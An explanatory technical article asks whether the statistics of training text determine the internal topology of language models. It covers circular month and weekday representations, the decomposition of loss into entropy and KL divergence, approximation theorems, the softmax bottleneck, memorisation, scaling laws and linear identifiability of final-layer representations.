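# Do the statistics of training text determine the internal topology of language models?

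## What does it mean to say that text fixes a language model's internal topology?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a corpus, a large body of writing. At each point in the text, the program predicts what comes next, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to raise the probability of the text that actually came next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start out this way. Researchers have found that, inside trained models, the numbers representing related concepts are arranged in an orderly way. The months of the year lie in a circle, the years of the twentieth century follow a curve, and a simple formula can recover a city's rough latitude and longitude from the numbers representing it.

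One explanation is that this order already existed in the corpus, in the pattern of which words appear near which, and that the model took on this order because it was flexible enough to take on almost any form. On this view, the statistics of the training text determine the model's internal topology. Most of the terms in that claim need definitions before anyone can test it.

### What is inside a language model

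A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Topological constraints on self-organisation in locally interacting systems* (2025) writes this distribution as P(s_i | s_{i−1}, …, s_{i−ω}), the probability of each possible token at position i given the previous ω tokens, where ω is the length of the model's context window. To generate text, the program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

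The distribution depends heavily on the preceding text. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured this in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. After prompts such as one asking which day falls two days after Monday, the names of the seven days together received 74% of the probability. After ordinary sentences that mention a weekday, such as one about a woman who missed her train, they received 2%.

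Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the model's average surprise at the actual next token. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is one bit if the probability was a half and three bits if it was an eighth.

Between the tokens and the probabilities there is only arithmetic on vectors. A vector is a list of numbers, and one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, often several thousand of them. Each token has an embedding, the vector that stands for it at the input. The network then computes a new vector for every position in the text, layer after layer, mixing in information from earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state. At the output each token has another vector, its unembedding. The model scores a token t by multiplying the final hidden state h with the unembedding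 u_t, entry by entry, and adding up the products. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(t | text so far) = exp(h·u_t) / Σ_v exp(h·u_v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

A hidden state can hold far more information than the embedding it started from. In *World Properties without World Models*, the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz (2026) passed the names of places and historical figures through Pythia-2.8B, a small open model that splits 97% of those names into more than one token. The embedding of a name's last token hardly identifies a person or a town, so the later layers have to combine the tokens into a name.

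Older and simpler methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn static embeddings, which give each word a single vector that stays the same in every context. In Barenholtz's example, "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". These methods learn only from the co-occurrence statistics of a corpus. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) write P_i for the frequency of word i and P_ij for the probability that words i and j appear in the same stretch of text. If two words occurred independently, P_ij would equal P_i·P_j. The ratio P_ij/(P_i·P_j) therefore measures how much more or less often the words appear together than they would by chance.

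Researchers cannot view a space of four thousand dimensions directly, so they simplify it. The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation once the earlier ones are removed. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences that combined 22 clock hours with the seven days of the week and recorded the hidden states at the name of the day. The first principal component tracked the hour almost entirely, and the days formed a ring in the plane of the next two. A linear probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to estimate a property, such as a city's latitude, from a weighted sum of the entries in a model's vector. If the probe works on vectors it was not trained on, those vectors contain the information, though the model may not use it.

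### Geometry and topology

A single entry in a vector usually means little by itself, so researchers compare the arrangement of many vectors. Quanta Magazine (2026) gives the example of recording two models' vectors for dog, cat, wolf, jellyfish and other animals, then comparing the overall shapes of the two clusters. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, calls this "measuring the similarity of similarities". The geometry of a representation is the distances and angles among its vectors. Its topology is the set of properties that stay the same when it is stretched or bent without tearing or gluing, such as the number of connected pieces and the presence of loops.

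Suppose a model's vectors for the twelve months lie on a loop, with December next to January. Stretching the loop into a long oval changes its geometry, because some months that were close together end up far apart. The topology stays the same, because following the months in order still leads back to the start. Changing the topology would require cutting the loop, say between December and January, which would leave a line with two ends.

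Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, make the distinction exact. They treat a concept as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For dates, the values run from 0 to 365 and the distance is the shorter way round the year, min(|x−y|, 365−|x−y|). They consider closed and bounded spaces. For these, if each value corresponds to exactly one direction of the model's vectors and vice versa, and a small change in the value changes the direction only slightly, then the correspondence is a homeomorphism, meaning that it is continuous both ways. The directions then have the same connected pieces, holes and branching points as the concept. A homeomorphism can still stretch distances by any amount, so January could take up half of the loop that the dates form.

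To recover lengths, Modell and colleagues need a stronger assumption. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. If, for nearby values, it depends only on the distance d between those values, through some smooth decreasing function g(d²) that is the same everywhere along the concept, then

L(γ) = √(−2g′(0)) · L(η)

where η is a path through the concept, γ is the matching path through the vectors, and L is length. The factor in front is a constant, so a week in March covers as much of the loop as a week in October. Even then the loop need not be a flat circle. The months in Mistral 7B, another open model, look circular in the first two principal components, but Modell and colleagues found that they also weave up and down through the next one.

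Claims about topology need different evidence from claims about geometry. Modell and colleagues ranked the years 1900 to 1999 by their position along the curve of vectors in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and compared that ranking with the calendar. The rank correlation was 0.97 on one standard measure and above 0.99 on another. Stretching the curve doesn't change the ranking, so this is fairly close to a test of topology. Most of the field's usual methods (measuring angles, distances or a probe's errors) test geometry, but many papers still call their findings "topology". *Topological constraints on self-organisation in locally interacting systems* uses the word in another sense, to mean which units in a system interact with which, and this is unrelated to the shape of a model's vectors.

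Even the claim that the months form a loop is often shorthand for a more modest finding, that they stand in cyclic order. Twelve months give twelve points, or twelve clusters of points, which contain no loop until a researcher draws a curve through them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), an early report of circular days and months, describes the months as clusters at the corners of a dodecagon with nothing in between. It also reports that the words "very early" and "very late" moved a weekday's vector towards the day before and the day after, which suggested that the gaps might represent times in between. Gupta and colleagues measured this movement in Llama. Clock times turned a weekday's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", turned it by similar amounts. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Gupta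 and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave like seven discrete states arranged in a circle.

### The claim in its holders' words

Barenholtz put the claim most vividly in a conversation with the biologist Michael Levin on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, *Discussion #1 with Elan Barenholtz*, which Audible's episode list dates to 30 November 2025. Barenholtz says that language models represent the distributional structure of the corpus and continue a sequence by "using just the internal topology of the data itself". Barenholtz compares transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, to jello, which takes the shape of its mould. Later in the conversation, Barenholtz describes two readings of training. On the first, the model uses the data to develop its own mathematical structure for predicting the next token. On the second, the model reflects a structure that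 the language already has, which is what allows it to predict the next token. Barenholtz favours the second reading and cites some small experiments with number sequences in support.

Barenholtz has also put the general idea in writing, which matters because conversational remarks in a software-made transcript are weak evidence for a theory. Barenholtz's newsletter carried an essay on "autogeneration" in June 2025, before the interview. The abstract of a talk for the Wolfram Institute defines autogeneration as a static property, which a body of data has if its own structure contains the rules for continuing it. Autoregression is the process of producing each new item from the items so far. According to the abstract, the autogenerative structure of natural language is "encoded in the corpus itself", in its long-range dependencies and its regularities of composition. Barenholtz's May 2026 essay,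 *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, describes an embedding as an address in a high-dimensional space where each point has only its position relative to the others, or "pure relations".

According to the Wolfram Institute abstract, Markovian models, which use only a fixed local neighbourhood, cannot build a "meaningful global topology". "Topology" isn't used in its mathematical sense here, and seems to mean something like the whole network of relations among tokens. Anyone testing the claim has to choose a more definite object, either the distances in that network or its loops and connected pieces.

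Barenholtz's research paper is much more guarded than the interview. *World Properties without World Models* proposes that the order inside a model may come from how words are distributed relative to one another, and need not come from what the words refer to. The paper is about what we can infer when a probe succeeds. It compares language models with static embeddings, and Barenholtz acknowledges that this comparison cannot separate the effect of corpus size from the effects of the training objective and architecture. The paper does not commit him to the view that the corpus is the only cause.

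The claim also depends on whether the structure in question belongs to the language or to a particular corpus. J. Mark Bishop, a professor emeritus at Goldsmiths in London, and the linguist Stephen Cowley are sympathetic to Barenholtz's theory but wary of phrases like "the structure of language". *How Do I Know What to Say Next?* (Bishop and Cowley, 2026) treats such phrases as shorthand for the statistical structure of the corpus, the trace that past communication happened to leave behind. That reading makes the claim easier to test, because one can train a model on a different collection of English texts and see whether its internal topology differs.

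### The argument in four steps

Jello takes the shape of its mould by gravity. For a language model, the same conclusion needs an argument, and the argument has four steps:

1. The loss is lowest when the model's next-token distribution equals that of the corpus.
2. Training brings a large network close to this lowest point.
3. The next-token distribution determines the vectors inside the network.
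4. The shape of those vectors mirrors a shape in the statistics of the text.

The opening step is a matter of definition and algebra. Write p for the corpus's distribution and q for the model's. The average loss is then

H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where H(p) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove, and the KL divergence is the extra loss from predicting with the wrong distribution. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q agree. Whether training actually gets near that point depends on the size of the network, the amount of text and the training procedure.

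The argument so far concerns only the model's outputs. A network's outputs could match the corpus perfectly even if its vectors for the months were in no recognisable order. Ruling this out requires showing that networks with the same outputs must also have the same internal structure, at least in the respects that matter. How similar the structures must be depends on the claim. Two networks that both arrange the months in a loop have the same topology even if they stretch the loop differently, which changes only its geometry.

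A corpus is a long string of symbols with no shape of its own, so someone has to define a distance between words before asking whether they form a loop. One natural choice is to count two months as close if they appear together more often than chance would predict. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months co-occur depends largely on the interval between them, and they derived the circle from this. A different statistic could give the same words a different shape.

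Co-occurrence statistics also contain much less information than the distribution that the model learns to predict. They record pairs of words in a shared stretch of text, whereas the next-token distribution can depend on everything in a long context. Barenholtz's abstract emphasizes these long-range dependencies, while the mathematics of Karkada and colleagues concerns pairs. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that pair counts still affect a model that learns so much more. Karkada and colleagues suggest one based on earlier studies, which found that language models learn simple correlations between tokens before complicated ones. Later learning may therefore build on a layout that the pair counts have already produced.

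### Three versions of the claim

On a strong reading of "determine", any sufficiently flexible network trained for long enough on the same text would end up with the same internal shapes, whatever its architecture and random starting values. The jello comparison, taken literally, implies this. James Betker of OpenAI, blogging as jbetker (2023), similarly wrote in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". Betker had trained many generative models and noticed that image generators of quite different designs produced the same images, given enough size and training time. But he was describing outputs and made no claim about the models' internal vectors.

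A moderate version is that corpus statistics are the main cause. One could then predict most of a shape from word counts without examining the model's internals, and the choice of network and training procedure would account for the rest. Karkada and colleagues take this position, concluding that representation manifolds, the smooth curves and surfaces on which the vectors of related concepts lie, "originate in the statistical symmetries of natural language". Elsewhere they call symmetry in the pair counts "a primary factor" in shaping what models represent, which leaves room for other factors.

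A weak version of the claim is that the statistics only constrain the structure. Different words tend to follow "January" and "July", so a network that predicts well must represent the two with different vectors. Whether the months' vectors form a circle or some other arrangement would depend on the learner, or on what the network has to calculate.

The bends in the curve of years show how a claim about geometry differs from a claim about topology. Karkada and colleagues trace such bends, which they call ripples, to the co-occurrence statistics. Modell and colleagues suggest that the bends help the network compute, because when a curve winds through more dimensions, the next layer can use simple linear operations to read more functions of the year from it, such as the square of the year as well as the year itself. Both explanations could be right. But if the bends depended mainly on what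 the next layer has to compute, networks with different designs could bend the same timeline differently after training on the same text. That would count against a strong claim about geometry, but not against a strong claim about topology, as long as the years still lay in order along a single unbroken curve.

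## In what sense can next-token prediction approximate any statistics of text?

The first two steps of the argument amount to the claim that next-token prediction can approximate any statistics of text. Part of this claim follows from elementary probability, but the rest holds only under unstated conditions.

### From single tokens to whole texts

Predicting one token looks like a narrow task, but a full set of next-token distributions gives the probability of every possible text. This follows from the chain rule:

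P(x_1, …, x_n) = P(x_1) · P(x_2 | x_1) · … · P(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1})

Suppose that 5% of texts open with "the", that "cat" follows an opening "the" 1% of the time, and that "sat" follows "the cat" 10% of the time. Then a text begins "the cat sat" with probability 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 20,000.

Every other statistic is a sum over texts. For example, the probability that "January" and "February" both appear in the first hundred tokens is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts in which they do. So a model with exactly the right next-token distributions also has the right pair counts, including the ones from which Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months. But the right pair counts don't guarantee the right next-token distributions. If the counts ignore order, a corpus that repeats only "dog bites man" has the same pair counts as one that alternates it with "man bites dog",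 but the two corpora have different distributions for the first token of a sentence.

Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, prove a stricter version. Each set of next-token distributions for contexts of every length corresponds to exactly one random process over endless sequences of tokens, and vice versa. The proof doesn't require the statistics to stay the same throughout the text. It treats writing as a random process that depends only on the preceding words, which Madden and colleagues acknowledge is an abstraction, since what an author writes may also depend on things outside the text, such as flowers by the road.

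This equivalence does not account for the computation needed to predict each token. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of a document that starts "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can easily produce correct documents like this by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that writes from left to right has to factor the number, which computer scientists often assume is intractable for products of two large random primes. The correct next-token distribution exists, but a model of limited size cannot compute it if the number is long enough.

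### What the loss measures

The split of the average loss into entropy and KL divergence takes one line of algebra. For a single context, let p(t) be the true probability of token t and q(t) the model's. Then

−Σ p(t) log q(t) = −Σ p(t) log p(t) + Σ p(t) log [p(t)/q(t)]

The first term on the right is the entropy, and the second is the KL divergence. Suppose a context has three possible continuations:

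| Continuation | True probability | Model's probability | Surprise under the true probabilities (bits) | Surprise under the model's (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 50% | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| B | 20% | 30% | 2.32 | 1.74 |
| C | 10% | 20% | 3.32 | 2.32 |
| Average, weighted by true probability | | | 1.16 | 1.28 |

The entropy is 1.16 bits, which is the lowest average loss any model can reach here. This model's loss is 1.28 bits, and the excess of 0.12 bits is the KL divergence. The model's surprise is lower than the true distribution's on B and C but higher on A, which occurs often enough to raise the average.

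Over a document the excesses add up. With 0.12 bits at every position, a thousand-token document accumulates about 120 bits, so on a (geometric) average the model gives real documents 2^120 times less probability than it should. Short stretches fare much better. Take any yes-or-no property of the next k tokens, such as whether they contain the name of a month. Cao and Vempala show that, averaged over real contexts, the model's continuations and the real ones differ in how often they have the property by at most

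√(kδ/2)

where δ is the excess loss per token in natural-logarithm units. If every context had the gap in the table, δ would be 0.085 and the bound for a single token would be 0.21. The actual gap for continuation A is 0.20, so the bound is nearly tight. For windows of 24 tokens it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. A low excess loss therefore does control all statistics at once, but only over windows that are short relative to how low it is.

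### Universality is a property of networks

The algebra does not guarantee that a good model exists. A program that ignores the context can be trained on the same loss, and the best such program assigns every token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the corpus. The best program that looks at only one preceding token reproduces the frequencies of adjacent pairs. The loss determines which member of a family of models is best. A family has the universal approximation property if, for any target function of a certain kind and any tolerance, some member comes within that tolerance of the target.

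Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved the classic approximation result for transformers. A transformer alternates attention layers, which mix information between positions, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The theorem says that for any continuous function from sequences of n vectors to sequences of n vectors, and any tolerance, some transformer approximates the function within that tolerance. The length n is fixed, the inputs must lie in a closed and bounded region, and the transformer adds trainable vectors that mark each position. The tolerance applies to the error averaged over all inputs, so the transformer may still be badly wrong in a small enough region.

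The proof essentially builds a lookup table. It divides the space of inputs into small cubes and replaces the function with one that is constant on each cube. Feed-forward layers round each input to its cube. Attention layers then give each position a value that depends on the whole sequence, so "I" gets different values in "I am happy" and "I am Bob". More feed-forward layers turn these values into the required outputs. Each layer can be tiny, with two attention heads of size one and four hidden units, but the number of layers grows like n(1/w)^{dn}, where n is the number of tokens, w the width of a cube and d the number of entries in each vector. Ten tokens, one entry per vector and cubes a tenth of a unit wide would require on the order of a hundred billion layers. Yun and colleagues show that this exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case for functions with no smoothness beyond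 continuity.

Unlike a language model, their transformer also gives every position access to the whole sequence, including later tokens. *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) proves a theorem for causal transformers, in which positions have no access to later tokens. The theorem covers all context lengths together, provided the target functions for different lengths extend to a single continuous function. Without that condition, no transformer of finite depth can approximate the targets uniformly at every length, so even this more recent theorem does not cover every conceivable set of statistics.

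In computer science, "universal" can also mean able to carry out any computation. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proves that existing language models have this ability when they generate text token by token, and that randomly initialised ones do too. A network with random weights has learned nothing from any corpus, so this kind of universality cannot be evidence about what a trained model learned from its text.

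Existence theorems also don't establish that training will find a network that can exist. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, demonstrate this with SpamLang, a deliberately trivial language in which every text is one randomly chosen symbol repeated to the end. One can set a transformer's weights by hand so that its loss on SpamLang after the first symbol is arbitrarily close to zero. Godey and Artzi trained a transformer with 106 million parameters (adjustable numbers), not counting its embeddings, on 41 million tokens of the language. It learned to repeat when there were 16,384 symbols, but with 131,072 it failed at every learning rate they tried, although each symbol should have appeared about 300 times. Samples from the failed models repeat a symbol for a few steps and then switch to other symbols.

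Godey and Artzi's explanation concerns how a network learns. After each prediction, the training procedure computes a correction for every token in the vocabulary and passes it back through the last layer, which is far narrower than the vocabulary. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3 and other open models, they found that 95–99% of the size of this signal is lost in that layer. Language models still learn a great deal, so the figure is better evidence that training is inefficient than that some patterns are impossible to learn. In a comparison of two-billion-parameter models that shared the same main network, the model with the widest output layer needed only about a sixteenth as much text to reach the final loss of the model with the narrowest.

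### The softmax bottleneck

The narrow last layer limits what a network can represent as well as how fast it learns. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) represent a language as a table of log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token. If a network's hidden states h and unembeddings u_t have d entries, every row of its table of scores h·u_t is a weighted sum of the same d rows, so the table has rank at most d. Turning the scores into log-probabilities shifts each row by a constant, which changes the rank by at most one. Therefore, if the true table has rank above d + 1, every network of that width predicts wrong probabilities in at least one context, however many layers it has.

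When d = 1, the log-odds between tokens a and b are h(u_a − u_b), where h, u_a and u_b are single numbers. If a and b have different unembeddings, they can be equally likely after some context only if h is zero there, which makes every token in the vocabulary equally likely. A wider network is less constrained, but real vocabularies contain around a hundred thousand tokens, while hidden states have at most a few thousand entries in most of the models tested.

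Does the true table have such a high rank? Yang and colleagues guessed that it does, because the words that follow a token depend so subtly on the context. "North" often precedes "Korea" in an article on international politics and rarely does in a textbook of American history. They could not measure the rank directly. As indirect evidence, they averaged several next-token distributions computed from different hidden states, which removes the cap. On the Penn Treebank, a standard test corpus, this lowered the perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with a slightly smaller network. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would give the same average surprise.)

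A more direct test suggests the opposite. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) used Pythia, whose developers released both the models and the exact order of the training text. Izzo took about 84,000 contexts from that text, counted what followed each one, and fitted the best possible table of rank 2,560 to those counts. That rank is the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table was limited only by its rank, with no network producing it, and it came much closer to the counts than any trained Pythia model did. The rank limit therefore cannot account for most of the models' error on those contexts. But 84,000 contexts is a tiny sample next to the roughly 300 billion predictions Pythia made in training, and a larger sample might need a higher rank. Godey and Artzi add that a width of two is enough to give the most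 likely token its correct probability, to any precision and for any vocabulary.

The cap is still relevant to the shapes inside a model. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) describes the output layer geometrically. All possible distributions over the vocabulary form a space with almost as many dimensions as there are tokens, and a network's predictions lie on a surface in that space with at most as many dimensions as the network's width. Training adjusts this surface to bring it as close as possible to the distributions of the text. Contexts therefore have to share a limited set of directions, which gives some reason to expect order among their vectors. Whether equal predictions require equal vectors is a separate question.

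### Contexts that occur once or never

A network trains on a finite corpus, which supplies only counts, so the distribution of the text has to be estimated. The estimated probability that a token follows a context is the number of times it does so, divided by the number of times the context occurs. This estimate is excellent for a context such as "of the". But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 strings of twenty tokens, and almost none of them can appear in any corpus. Izzo points out that strings of twenty or more tokens mostly occur once, and that when one recurs it is usually part of a longer duplicated passage. Pythia reads up to 2,048 tokens at a time, so about 99% of its training predictions involve contexts of twenty or more tokens.

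If a context occurs only once in the training text, the loss there is lowest when the model gives probability 1 to the token that came next. Suppose the context in the table above occurs once, and continuation B follows it. A model that has memorised the passage has zero loss there, whereas a model with the true probabilities has a loss of 2.32 bits. On new text, the memorising model would still give B probability 1, but it would be wrong four times in five, with an infinite loss each time. If a context never occurs, the ratio of counts is zero divided by zero, and any prediction fits the corpus equally well.

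Madden and colleagues worked out how many parameters a network needs to memorise arbitrary next-token distributions. A distribution over V tokens has V − 1 free numbers, since the probabilities must add up to one, so a network needs roughly N × V parameters to reproduce arbitrary distributions for N different contexts. They prove that a single-layer transformer can do this with that many parameters, up to a constant factor. Attention gives each context its own value, and a feed-forward layer spreads these values out until they are linearly independent. The output weights can then be found by solving a system of linear equations. Replacing attention with a weighted average of the tokens works just as well. The construction does not depend on the texts being in any language, and they compare it to fitting a polynomial through a set of points.

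They also checked whether ordinary training finds such solutions. Their data were up to 1,000 short children's stories from TinyStories, cut to ten tokens each, which gave 377 to 2,637 different contexts. The number of parameters needed to bring the loss within 1% of the lowest possible value grew roughly in line with the number of contexts. At this scale, training could get a network to memorise the data when it was only slightly larger than the minimum size required.

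If most of Pythia's 300 billion training contexts are distinct, memorising arbitrary next-token distributions for them would take something like 3 × 10^16 parameters, and the largest Pythia model has 1.2 × 10^10. Real text is far from arbitrary, so the true requirement could be much lower. Still, a model with so few parameters must treat many contexts alike, and the corpus doesn't determine which ones. That depends on the learner's own tendencies, or inductive bias.

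Izzo compared Pythia's next-token distributions with those in its training corpus and found that they matched closely for some contexts but not others. The tested contexts all occurred in the corpus, with roughly equal numbers of common and rare, short and long ones. For 20% of them, the model's probability for any set of next tokens was within 0.0056 of that set's frequency after the same context in the corpus. Agreement generally improved with model size and training length. Disagreement among the remaining contexts had a long tail, which included some frequent contexts with many plausible continuations.

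Some of the disagreement between models and corpus counts is random. Izzo measured how much chance matters by using copies of Pythia in several sizes, which its developers and others had retrained with new starting values and a new order of text. Copies of the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, differed more from one another than from the corpus. The reverse was true for the two larger sizes. Larger networks of the same design apparently depart from the counts in similar ways, which suggests a systematic effect of the architecture or the training procedure. These departures may not all be mistakes, because counts for rare contexts are poor estimates of what could have followed.

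Pythia's training text comes in blocks, and the model predicts each token only from earlier tokens in the same block. To reach the lowest possible training loss, the model only has to match the counts for strings that start at the beginning of a block. Yet the models matched the counts just as well for strings that start one token later, or 1,024 tokens later. They had learned to treat a phrase the same way wherever it begins. The training loss did not require this, so it is a clear example of what the learner itself contributes.

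### Learning the distribution behind the corpus

Matching the source of the text, rather than the particular sample, requires a guarantee about new documents. Cao and Vempala prove one for recurrent neural networks (RNNs), an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed number of values forward as its memory. Their standard is indistinguishability, which they define using a distinguisher, a program that reads text and outputs 0 or 1. The program receives the beginning of a real document followed by k more tokens, either from the document itself or from the model. If it outputs 1 about equally often in both cases, to within ε on average, it cannot tell the model from the source.

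The theorem covers all distinguishers that are RNNs below a certain size and running time. For any k and ε, minimising the next-token loss yields a model that none of these RNNs can distinguish from the source. The model's size grows only polynomially with k, 1/ε and the size of the distinguishers, and does not depend on document length.

The proof uses any successful distinguisher to improve the model. Suppose a distinguisher outputs 1 more often on the model's text than on real text, with a difference of α. Multiplying the probability of every k-token continuation it flags by e^{−α}, and rescaling the rest, gives a better model. Cao and Vempala show that this change reduces the loss by at least α²/4k, and that an RNN only slightly larger than the original can implement it. So if a slightly larger RNN, trained to its own lowest loss, does not improve on the original by at least ε²/4k, no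 distinguisher achieves a difference of ε or more. This conclusion does not require finding the distinguishers or knowing which features of the text they would use.

The loss starts at a finite value and cannot fall below zero, so improvements that large can happen only a limited number of times. Cao and Vempala choose the model's size at random from a range ten times as long as that limit. At least nine times in ten, the next size up then lowers the loss by less than that amount, and training two models is enough to confirm this.

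The theorem is about as close as anyone has come to a rigorous version of the slogan, but it depends on assumptions that the slogan omits. The procedure requires the RNN with the lowest loss among all those of a given size, and the theorem does not establish that gradient descent, the usual training method, will find it. The loss is averaged over the source of the documents, not over a finite corpus, and Cao and Vempala leave open how much text would be needed. The running time of the guaranteed model can grow exponentially with k. For some sources this seems unavoidable. For example, a small program can check a list of prime factors, but producing the list may be intractable. The theorem does not cover transformers. It also concerns only outputs, so it does not directly constrain the vectors inside the model.

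### How fast the loss falls

Developers have long known that a language model's loss falls as a power of the amount of training text, a regularity called a scaling law, but they had to measure the exponent by training models. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts this exponent from two properties of the text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows, which the paper describes as n^{−β}. The second is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. The next token's entropy given the last n tokens approaches a floor, and the gap shrinks as n^{−γ}.

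The derivation is short. In a corpus of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about P^{−1/2}. A real correlation at distance n stands out from this noise only if n^{−β} is larger, so the greatest usable distance is about P^{1/(2β)}. If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its excess loss is whatever it could have gained from looking further back, and this gives

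excess loss ∝ P^{−γ/(2β)}

Cagnetta and colleagues measured β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325 in TinyStories, which gives an exponent of 0.185. In WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they measured 0.94 and 0.265, which gives an exponent of 0.141. Ten times as much text should thus reduce the excess loss by about 35% for TinyStories and 28% for WikiText, and more than triple the usable distance for both. Transformers they trained from scratch on the two collections followed these predictions closely.

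This is good evidence that simple statistics of a corpus can govern the course of learning. It also bears on why pair counts matter to a model that learns far more than pairs. On this theory, a model starts to use words at a given distance only once the pair correlations at that distance can be distinguished from noise. One of the two measurements, however, depends on trained networks. Counting contexts directly is impractical beyond a few tokens, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of their best-trained models. Different designs, including some that are not transformers, gave consistent values, which supports their view that γ is a property of the text. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives scaling laws differently, starting from the uneven frequencies of words and the growth of vocabulary in longer texts. Cagnetta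 and colleagues regard its model of text as highly stylised and doubt how well it captures long-range dependencies.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the theory only over distances of a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models can take in more than 100,000. The theory also assumes that the network quickly learns to use any information within the usable distance. The researchers expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and for models based on counts of short strings, which would learn more slowly from the same text. But on simple artificial languages with a hidden hierarchy, convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, can do better than the theory predicts for transformers.

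## Does predicting the same distribution force models to have the same representations?

Two separately trained language models can give every token exactly the same probability after every context and still have different parameters. As Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) explain in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not what the network computes. So the third step of the argument, that the next-token distribution determines the vectors inside the network, has to be a claim about the vectors themselves rather than the parameters. A theorem supports this claim for the last layer.

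### The linear identifiability theorem

Identifiability is the extent to which a model's output distribution determines its internal vectors. Roeder and colleagues built on earlier work in nonlinear independent component analysis, a field that tries to recover hidden sources from mixed signals. Their theorem covers any model that computes probabilities with the softmax formula given earlier, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. Write h(x) and h′(x) for the final hidden states of two such models after a context x, and d for the number of entries in each. If the two models always make the same predictions, and their unembeddings are varied enough, then

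h′(x) = A·h(x)

for every context x. Here A is an invertible linear map, a fixed d-by-d table of numbers whose effect another such table can undo.

The proof is short. In the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, the sum over the vocabulary cancels, which leaves

log [P(a | x) / P(b | x)] = h(x)·(u_a − u_b)

The second model has the same probabilities, so h′(x)·(u′_a − u′_b) equals h(x)·(u_a − u_b). Each pair of tokens therefore gives one measurement of the hidden state along the direction u_a − u_b, and d measurements in independent directions determine a vector with d entries. Let L be the matrix whose columns are d such differences in the first model, and L′ the matching matrix in the second. Then LᵀH = L′ᵀH′ for the hidden states H = h(x) and H′ = h′(x), and solving for H′ gives H′ = AH, where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ. A depends only on the unembeddings, so it is the same for every context.

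The diversity condition requires d independent differences, which takes at least d + 1 tokens. Language models have far larger vocabularies than that. Roeder and colleagues add that if the unembeddings start from random values, the chance that the differences are exactly dependent is zero. If the condition failed, some direction would have no effect on any prediction, so a model's representations could take any value along it.

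The two networks can have different numbers of layers and different designs, as long as they share a vocabulary and their final layers have the same width. An extension by Marconato and colleagues, summarised in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026), relaxes the width condition by comparing only a linear subspace of each model's vectors. The strong version of the claim needs this kind of independence from architecture.

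The same algebra applies within a single model. If two contexts lead to exactly the same predictions, all d measurements agree, so the two final hidden states are equal.

### What a linear map preserves

A small example shows how much freedom A leaves. Suppose two models each have three tokens, A, B and C, and two entries in each hidden state. The first model's unembeddings for these tokens are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second's are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). Both are given four contexts, one about each season.

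| Context | Scores of A, B and C in both models | Hidden state in the first model | Hidden state in the second model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring | 0, 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Summer | 0, 0, 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Autumn | 0, −1, 0 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Winter | 0, 0, −1 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Both models produce the same scores and therefore the same probabilities. For example, both give token B a probability of 58% after the spring context. But the seasons lie at equal intervals on a circle in the first model, and in the same order on a narrow, slanted ellipse in the second.

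Any invertible linear map is a homeomorphism, so it preserves loops and connected pieces. If a continuous range of contexts traced out the circle in the first model, the same contexts would trace out the ellipse in the second. Exact agreement therefore fixes the topology of the last layer. It fixes the geometry only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch or shrink different directions by different amounts but cannot bend a straight line or put a kink in a smooth curve.

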